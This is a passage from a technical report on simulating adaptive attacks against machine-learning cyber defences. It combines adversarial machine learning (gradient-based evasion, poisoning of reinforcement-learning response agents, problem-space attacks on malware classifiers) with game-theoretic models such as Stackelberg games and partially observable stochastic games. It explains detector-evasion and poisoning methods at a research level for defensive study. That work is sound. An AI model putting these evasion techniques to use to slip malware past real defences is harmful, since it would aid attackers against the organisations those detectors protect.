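# Simulating adaptive attacks on learned cyber defences with adversarial machine learning and game theory

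## Learned defences, attacks on them, and the parts of a game

A learned defence is a security system whose decisions come from a model trained on data rather than from rules an analyst wrote. To simulate an adaptive attack on such a system, researchers build a contest in which an attacker studies the defence and changes tactics to defeat it, and the defender can change in turn. The work draws on adversarial machine learning, which studies how an opponent can make trained models fail, and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides.

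Three learned defences recur in this report. A network intrusion detector classifies traffic records as normal or malicious. A malware classifier does the same for programs, using features such as the system functions a program imports. A response agent acts on the network by isolating, patching or reconnecting machines.

Intrusion detectors are classifiers, and engineers train them the same way as malware classifiers. They collect labelled examples and turn each one into a list of numbers, its features. The model computes a score from the features using adjustable parameters, and a loss function L measures how far the score is from the correct label. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each of which reduces the average loss. After training, engineers deploy the model on unlabelled data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),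 a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, calls these two periods the training stage and the deployment stage.

A response agent has no labelled examples to learn from, so it learns by reinforcement. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to its next action. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, built such an agent for an emulated network of 32 nodes and 48 links, whose central controller can reconfigure every connection. The agent observes 80 binary values, one for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). It has 68 possible actions: isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, move a critical server to one of three locations, or do nothing. The reward depends on whether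 the server is safe, how many nodes it can still reach, how many are compromised, the penalty for moving the server, and whether the action was valid.

The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In Q-learning, a standard method for doing this, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Han and colleagues trained one agent on this principle and a second with an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value estimate together. Both agents protected the server, and the first kept 21 nodes uncompromised and connected to it, while the second kept 20.

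### Attacks on trained models

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a deployed model misjudges it, as when a malware author alters a program until the classifier scores it as harmless. A poisoning attack corrupts the data from which the model learns, for instance by adding malicious traffic labelled "normal" to the training set. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks in security targeted systems that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008.

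Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Many security settings fall between the two, and an attacker may know which features a detector uses but not its parameters. The white-box assumption is strong, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a test against the worst case.

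White-box access matters because it allows a gradient-based attack. During training, the algorithm computes how the loss changes as the parameters move. The attacker runs the same calculation the other way round, holding the parameters fixed and computing how the loss changes as each input number moves. The result, the gradient, shows which features to push, and in which direction, to make the model more wrong. The best-known version, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, does this in a single step:

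x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and ε is the size of the change the attacker allows.

Suppose a toy detector scores a connection as 0.6 × failed logins + 0.1 × megabytes sent − 0.3 × minutes of duration, and raises an alarm above 2. An attack with four failed logins, five megabytes sent and a duration of one minute scores 2.6 and sets off the alarm. The weights are the gradient of the score, and they reveal an easy way to evade detection. If the attacker stretches the same session to four minutes, the score falls to 1.7. In a neural network the gradient differs from point to point, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute it after each. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with one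 of the earliest methods of this kind, which the group tested on PDF files and images of handwritten digits.

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient directly, and so usually trains a substitute model on the target's outputs and attacks the substitute. The altered input often fools the target too. A harder obstacle is that the arithmetic above changes numbers, whereas an attacker has to change a program that must still run, or traffic that must still arrive. Not every change in the numbers corresponds to a possible change in these real objects (the "problem space").

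Response agents are open to the same kinds of attack. Han and colleagues poisoned the training of their agents in two ways. In the first, the attacker reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing those whose reversal raised the loss most. This slowed the agent's learning, sometimes a great deal, but it still learned the best actions. In the second, the attacker falsified two readings at each step, making one clean node appear compromised and one compromised node appear clean. The attacker tried every node in turn and kept the two false readings that most lowered the agent's estimate of its preferred action. This did far more damage, reducing the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3 for the Q-learning agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the other. When the attacker could falsify only a handful of fixed nodes, the damage was smaller, but the agents still saved less than half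 as many nodes as before. Attackers who worked from substitute agents did almost as well as those with access to the real one.

### Opponents who react

The usual way to test a detector is to hold back some recorded attacks from training and count how many of them it catches. The attackers acted before the detector existed and could not adapt to it, so the count measures the defence against an opponent who does not react.

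Real opponents do react to defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security* (Abraham, de Vel and Montague, 2018), a scoping study for the Australian Department of Defence, opens with a case from VirusTotal, an online service that runs submitted files through several dozen commercial antivirus scanners. In 2014, two years after Google bought the service, an independent researcher named Brandon Dixon went through its logs and found three hacker groups using it to test their malware: Comment Crew, which the study ties to China's military, a group in China known as NetTraveler, and one believed to be in Iran. Dixon could see them add, delete and modify lines of code until the malware went undetected. Kim Zetter made the practice public in *Wired*, and Dissent (2014) excerpted her reporting in *A Google Site Meant to Protect You Is Helping Hackers Attack You*.

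Abraham and colleagues describe this as successful adversarial learning against every available commercial scanner. That slightly overstates the role of machine learning, since scanners of that period also relied heavily on fixed signatures, which malware can evade without fooling any trained model. It is still strong evidence of adaptation. The groups needed only a free service that showed whether their last edit had worked, without gradients or inside knowledge. A test set made from their finished malware would not have shown how they would adapt to the next scanner.

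The study also describes a poisoning case from the same service, though the evidence for it is weaker. The Russian firm Kaspersky Lab "is believed" to have submitted harmless system files labelled as malicious, so that rivals that trained on the shared samples began to flag legitimate files. Kaspersky has denied doing this.

### The parts of a game

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for an opponent who reacts. Take a defender who can afford deep inspection on only one of two channels each day, email or web, and an attacker who must choose a channel without knowing which one the defender has picked. These two are the players. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing, here simply which channel to inspect or to use. A payoff is the number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose the attacker gains nothing when caught, 2 from an undetected attack by email and 1 from an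 undetected attack by web:

| Attacker's payoff | Attacker uses email | Attacker uses web |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects email | 0 | 1 |
| Defender inspects web | 2 | 0 |

A game is zero-sum if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, as when the attacker steals a fixed sum from the defender's account.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. If the defender always inspects email, the attacker's best response is to attack by web, for a payoff of 1. The defender can do better by choosing at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. If the defender inspects email with probability 2/3, an email attack earns 2 × 1/3 on average and a web attack earns 1 × 2/3. Both equal 2/3, so no choice of attack gives the attacker a higher average payoff.

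The attacker's matching mixture, which uses email one time in three, leaves the defender indifferent too. The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. That is, Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for each player i and every alternative s′ᵢ, where U is the payoff and s₋ᵢ is the opponent's strategy. The attacker uses email, the richer channel, less often because the defender guards it more. A test on past attacks, perhaps mostly by email, would not predict this. In larger games the computed strategies only approximate an equilibrium. Their exploitability, the most a player could still gain by deviating, measures how far off they are.

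So far both sides have chosen at once. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other observes the commitment and responds. A vendor who ships a malware classifier is the leader when criminals can buy a copy and test against it. In the example, a defender known to inspect only email loses 1 every time, but committing to the two-in-three mixture adds no expected loss, even if the attacker knows the odds, provided the attacker cannot foresee the day's draw. According to Dasgupta and Collins, most game models of adversarial learning make the defender the leader because the makers of spam and traffic filters often publish their methods.

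In a general-sum game, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. This is often the case in security. For example, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time without benefiting the attacker. Dasgupta and Collins cite work by Michael Brückner and colleagues, who object that zero-sum models of adversarial learning are too pessimistic because they assume the attacker benefits from every harm the defender suffers. However, general-sum games need more complicated techniques than two-player zero-sum games, which can be solved with linear programming, a fast and well-understood method.

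An intrusion also unfolds over many steps and involves chance events, and each side sees only part of what is happening. The formal model for this is the partially observable stochastic game, which has the same parts as the email example, except that each side chooses a policy instead of making a single choice.

### Why the two fields need each other

Adversarial machine learning has many methods for fooling a model, but researchers have usually applied them only once, to a fixed model. Abraham and colleagues reviewed the proposed countermeasures in January 2018 and complained that most assumed an attacker unaware of the defence, and that their designers had tested them only against weak attacks. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had by then defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. Most of the work concerned images. Practice has improved since, and the definition of a white-box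 attack in Vassilev and colleagues now covers an attacker who knows what protections the defender has added. But a single attack, even one that takes account of the defence, leaves out the later rounds, in which the defender retrains and the attacker returns. Dasgupta and Collins found the same gap even among game-theoretic models, many of which let the defender learn from a single round of interaction.

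Cyber games have the opposite weakness. They follow the moves and countermoves across a network but tend to reduce the detector to a number. In the network of Han and colleagues, detection works 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The attacker cannot increase its 10% chance of going undetected, although the groups on VirusTotal were working to increase theirs. Even the poisoning experiments give the attacker the two false readings per step without showing how anyone would obtain them from a working detector.

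In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between a spam filter and its attacker as a game, in which the attacker incurred a cost for altering messages and the filter anticipated the alterations. The Australian scoping study proposed extending this approach to simulated networks. One of its work packages would formulate security games in which the learning algorithm itself is a player. Another would extend these to stochastic games, solved by reinforcement learning under progressively poorer information, until players observe only the environment and their own actions and costs. A third plans a demonstration platform where attacking and defending teams could try their methods against each other. As of January 2018, the simulation had only three hosts and eight switches, with an attacker that spread to every neighbouring node and a Q-learning defender that worked out which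 two links to cut.

*Simulation for Cyber Risk Management* (Shetty, Ray and colleagues, 2019), a set of position statements for that year's Winter Simulation Conference, made the same proposal to specialists in simulation. In it, Nathaniel Bastian argued for using simulation to generate manipulated examples for training malware classifiers, and Quanyan Zhu argued for building game theory into simulation to counter adversarial machine learning. The paper offers little evidence for the proposal. Bastian relied on an unpublished bachelor's thesis, and no experiment in the paper combines the two ideas.

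Han and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the scoping study, published their paper seven months after it and used a larger version of the same kind of network. They model the contest as a two-player zero-sum game, but their attacker has one deterministic strategy, spreading towards the network's backbone and the server's subnet by a fixed rule. They leave an attacker that learns to future work. The agents therefore learned at most a best response to that one attacker, and the experiment cannot show how many of the 21 nodes would survive an attacker free to pick another route.

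## Writing the contest down as a game

To simulate an adaptive attacker, a researcher must first write the contest down as a game by deciding who moves first, what each side sees before it moves, what each side values, and whether the contest involves one decision or many. The same detectors can look good or bad depending on these choices, as a small invented example shows.

### Two detectors and three attacks

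A defender can run one of two detectors, A or B. The attacker has a plain attack, a version altered to evade A and a version altered to evade B. Each detector catches each attack with a known probability:

| | Plain attack | Altered to evade A | Altered to evade B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Detector B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The defender wants a high detection rate and the attacker wants a low one, so for now the game is zero-sum. In a test on recorded attacks, all of them plain, A has the higher detection rate, 0.95 to 0.90.

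If the defender moves first and the attacker can see which detector is running, the attacker can choose the malware version to match. Against A, the attacker sends the version altered to evade A, and the detection rate is 0.20, the lowest number in A's row. Against B, the attacker sends the version altered to evade B, and the rate is 0.30. B is now the better choice, although it scored lower than A in the test.

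As in the email example, the defender can do better still by choosing at random and keeping the draw secret. Let p be the probability of running A. The version altered to evade A is then caught at a rate of 0.20p + 0.70(1 − p), or 0.70 − 0.50p. For the version altered to evade B the rate is 0.80p + 0.30(1 − p), or 0.30 + 0.50p. The attacker will send whichever has the lower rate. As p rises, the first rate falls and the second climbs, so the lower of the two is at its highest where they meet:

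0.70 − 0.50p = 0.30 + 0.50p, which gives p = 0.4 and a detection rate of 0.50.

The plain attack would be caught with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.92, so the attacker drops it. The attacker can also limit the detection rate to 0.50 by sending the two altered versions equally often. A then catches half of them (the average of 0.20 and 0.80), and so does B (the average of 0.70 and 0.30). The two mixtures are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the detection rate is 0.50 whether the sides choose at the same time or the defender announces the probabilities first.

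Suppose the attacker has to go first, and a threat report tells the defender which version is in circulation before the defender picks a detector. The best detector for each version catches 0.95 of the plain attacks, 0.70 of those altered to evade A and 0.80 of those altered to evade B, so the attacker chooses the version altered to evade A.

The result also depends on how often the two sides decide. A defender who draws a detector once and keeps it for a year gives the attacker time to find out which one it is. The expected detection rate then falls to 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.26, which is lower than the 0.30 from openly running B all year.

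### One-shot classification games

The early games in this research were about spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets a classifier against an adversary who can alter malicious messages but not innocent ones. The classifier gains utility from correct decisions and loses it for errors and for each feature it measures. The adversary gains utility when a malicious message gets through and loses it by making changes, so it alters a message only if the gain exceeds the loss.

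Each player moves once. The filter is a naive Bayes model, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the scores. The adversary computes which changes to a spam message would bring the total below the filter's threshold with the least effort. For every incoming message x′, the filter then adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the adversary would have turned into x′, and uses the sum as the probability that a spam message arrives as x′.

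Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The adversary gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost 1 point for each word it added. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 under attack. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the aware one missed 164. These are large improvements, but the aware filter was given the adversary's exact penalties and method, and the adversary did not account for the filter's adaptation.

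Dasgupta and Collins describe both players in this game as playing a Nash equilibrium, but the experiment computed only one best response for each side. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists for a special case, in which every alteration either has a cost of one unit or is impossible, and left open whether one exists in general. When they let the players continue for more rounds, the game never settled. Spammers added innocent-looking words, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent, the spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

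Dalvi's adversary knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, replaced that knowledge with queries: the attacker submits messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and has an ideal message xᵃ that it would most like to send. The cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. The attacker's payoff improves as this cost falls, and its goal is the cheapest message that passes. The defender makes no move after training the filter, so this is half a game, a way to compute the attacker's best response without seeing inside the classifier.

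The main result concerns linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close as it likes to the lowest possible cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the features are either present or absent and every change has the same cost, the attacker can find a message with at most twice the minimum cost. It starts from a message that passes the classifier, then undoes changes one at a time or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still passes.

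Lowd and Meek tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker came within 17% of the lowest cost. The median run against a naive Bayes filter took 261,000 queries with a dictionary of 23,000 words, and 25,000 with only the 1,000 most common words. These medians leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs in which the attacker never found a word change that altered the filter's decision. Even 25,000 is a lot of test emails to send to a filter that someone may be watching, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what the attacker learned would still hold after the filter was next retrained.

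In later games, both sides optimise. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) models a learner who chooses a predictive model and an adversary who changes the data it will be applied to, each without seeing the other's choice. The two have separate cost functions, so the game is general-sum. The main result is a set of conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the paper also gives algorithms to find it. Uniqueness is useful because, with several equilibria, each side might choose its strategy from a different one, and the resulting pair need not be an equilibrium. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) developed equilibrium versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine and tested them on spam.

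In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer changed the order of moves so that the learner is the leader and the spam sender takes the finished filter into account when writing new messages. The learner therefore solves one optimisation inside another. For each candidate model, it works out the data that would minimise the sender's cost, and then it picks the model with the lowest cost to itself on that data. This formulation overstates the danger if attackers cannot inspect the filter.

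In these prediction games the learner settles on a single model, as the defender did above when choosing B for 0.30. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, allowed the defender to randomise over every possible classifier. Their defender faces someone who is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user. An attacker who chooses behaviour v earns R(v), and pays c_d if the classifier flags it. The payoffs are

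U_A = R(v) − c_d · [1 if flagged, otherwise 0]

U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · F,

where c_fa is the cost of a false alarm and F is the fraction of normal behaviour that the classifier flags.

The equilibrium follows from making each side indifferent between the options it mixes. An attacker will mix several attacks only if they have the same expected payoff, so an attack worth one unit more must have a detection probability higher by 1/c_d. The defender can achieve this by drawing a threshold at random and flagging every behaviour worth more than that to an attacker. With 20 possible behaviours, this leaves the defender 21 classifiers to choose from instead of more than a million.

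The attacker must in turn leave the defender indifferent about flagging v. If α(v) is the probability that the attacker uses v, flagging it gains the defender c_d · α(v). It costs ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · P_N(v) in false alarms, where P_N(v) is how often normal users do the same thing. Setting the two equal gives

α(v) = ((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) · P_N(v).

So the attacker copies the pattern of normal use, but only among the most rewarding behaviours. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the attacker keeps the reward R(v) even when caught. They acknowledge that this is reasonable for a malicious app that earns money until the store removes it, but wrong for a spam message that nobody receives. The model also assumes that both sides know every payoff, which real opponents seldom do.

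### When a zero-sum payoff misleads

The false-alarm term makes the game general-sum, but Dritsoula and colleagues could solve it as a zero-sum game because, for any given classifier, the false-alarm cost is the same whatever the attacker does. Adding that cost to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing which attack the attacker prefers.

An attacker's choice can affect how often a service is shut down, and therefore how much shutdowns cost the defender. In another invented example, a thief can steal data quietly, for a gain of 4 and a 0.2 chance of setting off an alarm, or quickly, for a gain of 10 and a 0.9 chance. The defender loses whatever the thief gains. The defender can either keep the service running despite alarms or set it to shut down automatically at every alarm. A shutdown stops the theft but costs the defender 12 in lost business.

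If the service always runs, the thief steals quickly and the defender loses 10. Under the shutdown rule, quick theft earns the thief only 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, while quiet theft earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the thief chooses quiet theft. The defender then loses an average of 3.2 to theft and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 to outages, a total of 5.6, which is less than the loss of 10 without the rule.

A zero-sum model also counts the defender's losses from outages as gains for the thief. Under the shutdown rule, quick theft then appears to earn 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and quiet theft 5.6. The modelled attacker therefore chooses quick theft to cause outages, which don't benefit the real thief. Leaving the service running loses the defender 10, which is less than 11.8, so a defender who follows the model leaves it running. The shutdown rule would have limited the loss to the real thief to less than 10.

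One could also make the game zero-sum by counting only what the thief steals. This leaves out the losses from shutdowns, so the rule would be the defender's best choice in the model even if each shutdown caused a loss of 100, which would make the defender's real loss 23.2.

The rule also has to be binding, because once the thief has gone quiet, the defender would rather let the service run and lose 4, and a thief who foresees this will go back to stealing quickly. Moving first therefore helps the defender here, although announcing the probabilities first made no difference in the two-detector game. The zero-sum version would be right for a saboteur or an extortionist, whose aim is the outage itself, but badly wrong for a botnet operator, who needs the infected network to keep working.

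### Many decisions with partial information

A spam filter can treat each message as a separate decision. A response agent cannot, because isolating a machine now changes what both sides can do later. The partially observable stochastic game (POSG) covers this case. For two players it consists of:

- a set of states S, and a probability distribution b₀ for the starting state
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i
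- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions
- a set of observations Oᵢ for each player, and a rule Zᵢ(oᵢ | s′, a₁, a₂) for how likely each one is
- a reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) for each player
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

At each step, both players act, collect their rewards and receive new observations, while the true state stays hidden. A policy πᵢ can use everything player i has observed so far and can randomise its choice of actions. Player i's payoff from a pair of policies is their expected total reward over the T steps, Uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = E[Σ Rᵢ], optionally with later rewards discounted. If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with hidden information, so researchers can train a best response to it.

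*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) applies this definition to a computer network. The state of device i is a pair (dᵢ, cᵢ), where dᵢ records its configuration, such as the operating system and applications, and cᵢ records whether and how the attacker has compromised it. The defender sees the configurations but not the compromises. The attacker sees which devices it has compromised, but has to probe the others to learn their configurations.

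An exploit is a tuple (Xₑ, τₑ, cₑ, pₑ, Δxₑ). It works only on devices whose state is in Xₑ, takes τₑ steps, costs the defender cₑ, succeeds with probability pₑ, and changes the device's state by Δxₑ. Lanier and Vorobeychik draw the exploits from the US National Vulnerability Database. The defender can run or retrain a detector, probe outside devices, save a checkpoint, reset to an earlier one, reconfigure or update a device, and remove devices or connections from the network.

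The game uses a real learned detector instead of giving the defence a fixed probability of success. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like during a period before the attack, then flags unusual traffic. Probes and exploits create traffic, so the attacker's choices affect its chance of being caught. The defender also chooses how long to collect training data. Waiting longer yields more data, but the data is poisoned if the attacker is already active.

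Ordinary work enters the game as workloads, each a tuple (X_w, τ_w, v_w): the device states in which the job can run, the time it takes and its value to the defender. If a device cannot run a job, the simulator tries the devices it can reach, and if none of them can run it the job fails. A reset removes malware but also throws away recent work. The defender's payoff is

U_D = E[value of completed workloads − attacker's rewards from compromised devices − cost of defensive actions].

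In CyGym, the attacker's payoff is its rewards from compromised devices minus the cost of its own actions. Lost work adds nothing to that payoff, whereas the zero-sum model of the shutdown counted it as a gain for the attacker.

Zero-days, exploits that the defender does not yet know about, are hard to model in a standard game, which assumes that both sides know all the available moves. The usual remedy is a Bayesian game. Dasgupta and Collins explain that a player in such a game knows the probability of each opponent type but not the opponent's actual type. In CyGym the type is the attacker's secret exploit z. Both sides know the distribution from which z comes, but only the attacker knows z, so only the attacker's policy can depend on it. Once the attacker uses the exploit, the defender knows it too. Lanier and Vorobeychik regard the shared distribution as a mild assumption, since it can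 be uniform. But even a uniform distribution needs a list of possible exploits, which a defender facing a truly new kind of attack would not have.

### The Volt Typhoon case study

Lanier and Vorobeychik apply the model to Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that, according to US agencies, has compromised critical American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. Their network starts with 10 devices and can grow to 20, and the simulation runs for 30 steps. The devices are Windows servers, three of them domain controllers, which manage logins for the rest. The attacker starts with 40% of the active hosts already compromised and owns five machines outside the network. Two known vulnerabilities are spread across services such as remote desktop and the VPN. The defender gets a reward of 1 for each completed workload, and the attacker gets 1 per step for each compromised device.

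DOAR, an algorithm that repeatedly adds improved responses to a small game, computes a policy for each side. Lanier and Vorobeychik compare these with random play and with doing nothing. For the defender there is also a preset routine, a scan every 7 days and a full reset every 30. The attacker's average payoffs, rounded, are:

| Attacker | Computed defence | Random defence | No defence | Preset defence |
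|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | 1,328 | 1,429 | 1,274 | 840 |
| Random | 1,085 | 1,176 | 1,237 | 1,044 |
| No attack | 971 | 991 | 918 | 702 |

The computed attacker does better against the computed defence than either alternative, as it should in an equilibrium. But an attacker that does nothing still earns 971, nearly three-quarters of the computed attacker's payoff, because it starts with many footholds. Much of the payoff therefore depends on how the game starts and how well the defender removes those footholds.

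The preset column shows why the defender's payoff has to be separate from the attacker's. The computed attacker earns 840 against the preset routine and 1,328 against the computed defence, so the routine would be the better defence in a zero-sum game. But the defender's own payoff is −442.2 with the routine, compared with −14.7 with the computed defence, because it also includes deductions for the routine and for the work it interrupts.

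In the same column, the computed attacker earns less than random play against the preset routine, 840 compared with 1,044. DOAR trained it against the computed defender, and it was not retrained for the routine. An attacker who adapted to the routine would earn at least 1,044, so 840 understates the threat to an organisation that scans and resets on a schedule.

The comparison shows that the computed policies beat some obvious alternatives on a small simulated network. Lanier and Vorobeychik take it as confirmation that the pair of policies is an approximate equilibrium, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the comparison includes only a few simple alternatives, none of which learns. It cannot show how much a new attacker, trained specifically against the computed defence, would gain.

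They also varied the value of each job between 0.1, 1 and 10. As work became more valuable, the defender scanned less, because defending interrupts work. When defensive actions greatly reduced its payoff, it stopped defending altogether. This makes sense given the payoffs, but it would be risky to take as advice, because the experiment raises the value of work without raising the damage from a compromised device. A company with valuable work usually also has more to lose from an intrusion.

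In the zero-day case, a longer list of possible exploits helped the defender when the number of flaws stayed at ten, spread across ten devices, because the attacker's one secret exploit was less likely to work on any given device. When the number of flaws grew with the list, the attacker gained. Telling the defender which exploit the attacker held helped most when the list was short.

The attacker in the case study has three moves: probe, attack and pass. It can lower its chance of detection by choosing when and where to act. An evasion attack on the detector would disguise the traffic itself, but the attacker has no move for that.

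## Turning attack methods into moves the attacker can make

To let a simulated attacker disguise its traffic, a researcher has to turn an attack method into a move in the game. The move can be a choice from a fixed set of altered attacks, each with a measured success rate, or a new search against the current defence.

### A menu or a search

To build a menu, the researcher runs every attack method against every detector before the game starts and records how often the altered attacks get through. These rates go into a table like the one for detectors A and B, so playing the game only requires looking them up.

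Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, measured rates of this kind on NF-UQ-NIDS, a public collection of connection records that covers twenty types of attack. Alatawi used eight published evasion methods, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method, to alter malicious records against one neural network, then tried the same records on fourteen other detectors. On unaltered traffic, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had a balanced accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for LightGBM, another tree-based model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic let through. When the test included altered records, the ranking reversed, as it did for A and B, with LightGBM scoring 0.91 and the random forest 0.82.

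Alatawi then trained a new detector, made up of a group of models, on both altered and ordinary records, and the average success rate of the attacks fell from 0.41 to 0.03. The attacks still targeted the original neural network, and the new detector had trained on records altered by the same eight methods. A game that used 0.03 as the attacker's chance of success would make this detector almost unbeatable, even though no attack in the experiment targeted it.

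A search does target it. The attacker tries changes, sees which ones work against the defence now in place, and starts again when the defence changes. Adversarial training, a common way to harden a model, already contains a search like this. It solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a training example with the correct label y, and L is the loss. The inner step finds the permitted change δ that makes the model most wrong, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. According to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, this takes eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

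With a menu of eight attacks and fifteen detectors, the researcher measures each of the 120 pairs once. With a search, the researcher must search again every time the defender retrains, but the payoffs stay current. If the defender retrains detector A on the malware altered to evade it, the detection rate of 0.20 in the two-detector table no longer holds, and an attacker with only that table cannot alter the malware again. A menu also leaves out any attack that nobody thought to list.

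A search can get stuck too, which lowers the attacker's success rate and makes the defence look stronger than it is. The search also explores only the changes that the researcher has allowed.

### Changing the numbers and changing the program

For either kind of move, the researcher has to define which changes are possible. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the definitions that much of the later work uses. A feature mapping φ turns a program z into a list of numbers, x = φ(z), which a malware classifier takes as input. The classifier computes a score hᵢ(x) for each class i and outputs the class with the highest score.

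Suppose the attacker wants the program to end up in class t, "harmless". The attacker's objective is

f(x) = (highest score of any other class) − hₜ(x),

which is negative when the classifier picks t. A feature-space attack looks for the change δ that

minimises f(x + δ), subject to δ satisfying Ω,

where Ω is a set of rules about the numbers, for example that the attacker can add a feature but not remove one. The attacker can also insist on a safety margin, f(x + δ) < −κ, which is useful when the attacker has only an imperfect copy of the classifier.

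In a problem-space attack, the attacker changes the program itself. A transformation T turns one program into another, and the attacker looks for a sequence of transformations after which the classifier puts φ(T(z)) in class t. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that the designer of such an attack has to spell out:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can do to the object automatically, such as adding code but not deleting it.
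- **Preserved semantics:** the altered object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- **Plausibility:** a person who inspects the object should take it for a genuine one.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive steps that involve no machine learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

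Several earlier attacks on malware classifiers do not meet these standards. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares what the app may do. The app still works, but a defender can detect permissions that it never uses and strip them out. An attack by Ishai Rosenberg and colleagues left traces that simple tools can find. Wei Yang and colleagues may have changed what their apps did, which could explain why many of the altered apps failed.

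Windows programs also have a rigid structure. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reduces the requirements to three: the altered file must keep its format, still run and stay malicious. The header records how many sections the file has and how to load them into memory, so an attacker who adds a section must update the header to match.

An attacker who solves the feature-space problem first may be unable to build a program with the resulting numbers, because the mapping φ usually has no inverse. Many programs can share one list of numbers, and some lists belong to no program. In image recognition, the attacker can often follow the gradient back through the mapping to the individual pixels. But whether a program imports a certain function is a yes-or-no fact with no gradient, so the attacker has to try real transformations and check the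 features they produce.

Modified programs rarely have exactly the features the attacker wanted. Suppose the gradient indicates that making a malicious app look more like a calendar would lower its malicious score. The attacker copies in a working piece of calendar code, which also needs a network function and an extra permission, and one of these may raise the score again. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. A feature-space attack leaves them out, so it can overstate the attacker's success. It can also understate that success if Ω, the set of limits on feature changes, rules out large changes that are easy to make in a real program.

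Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware classifiers that transplants code from one app into another. In tests using a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded both DREBIN, a well-known classifier, and a version of DREBIN hardened against evasion. Altering an app took a few minutes on average. They conclude that criminals could feasibly offer this as a service, though that doesn't show that real attackers would use it.

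### Traffic features that depend on each other

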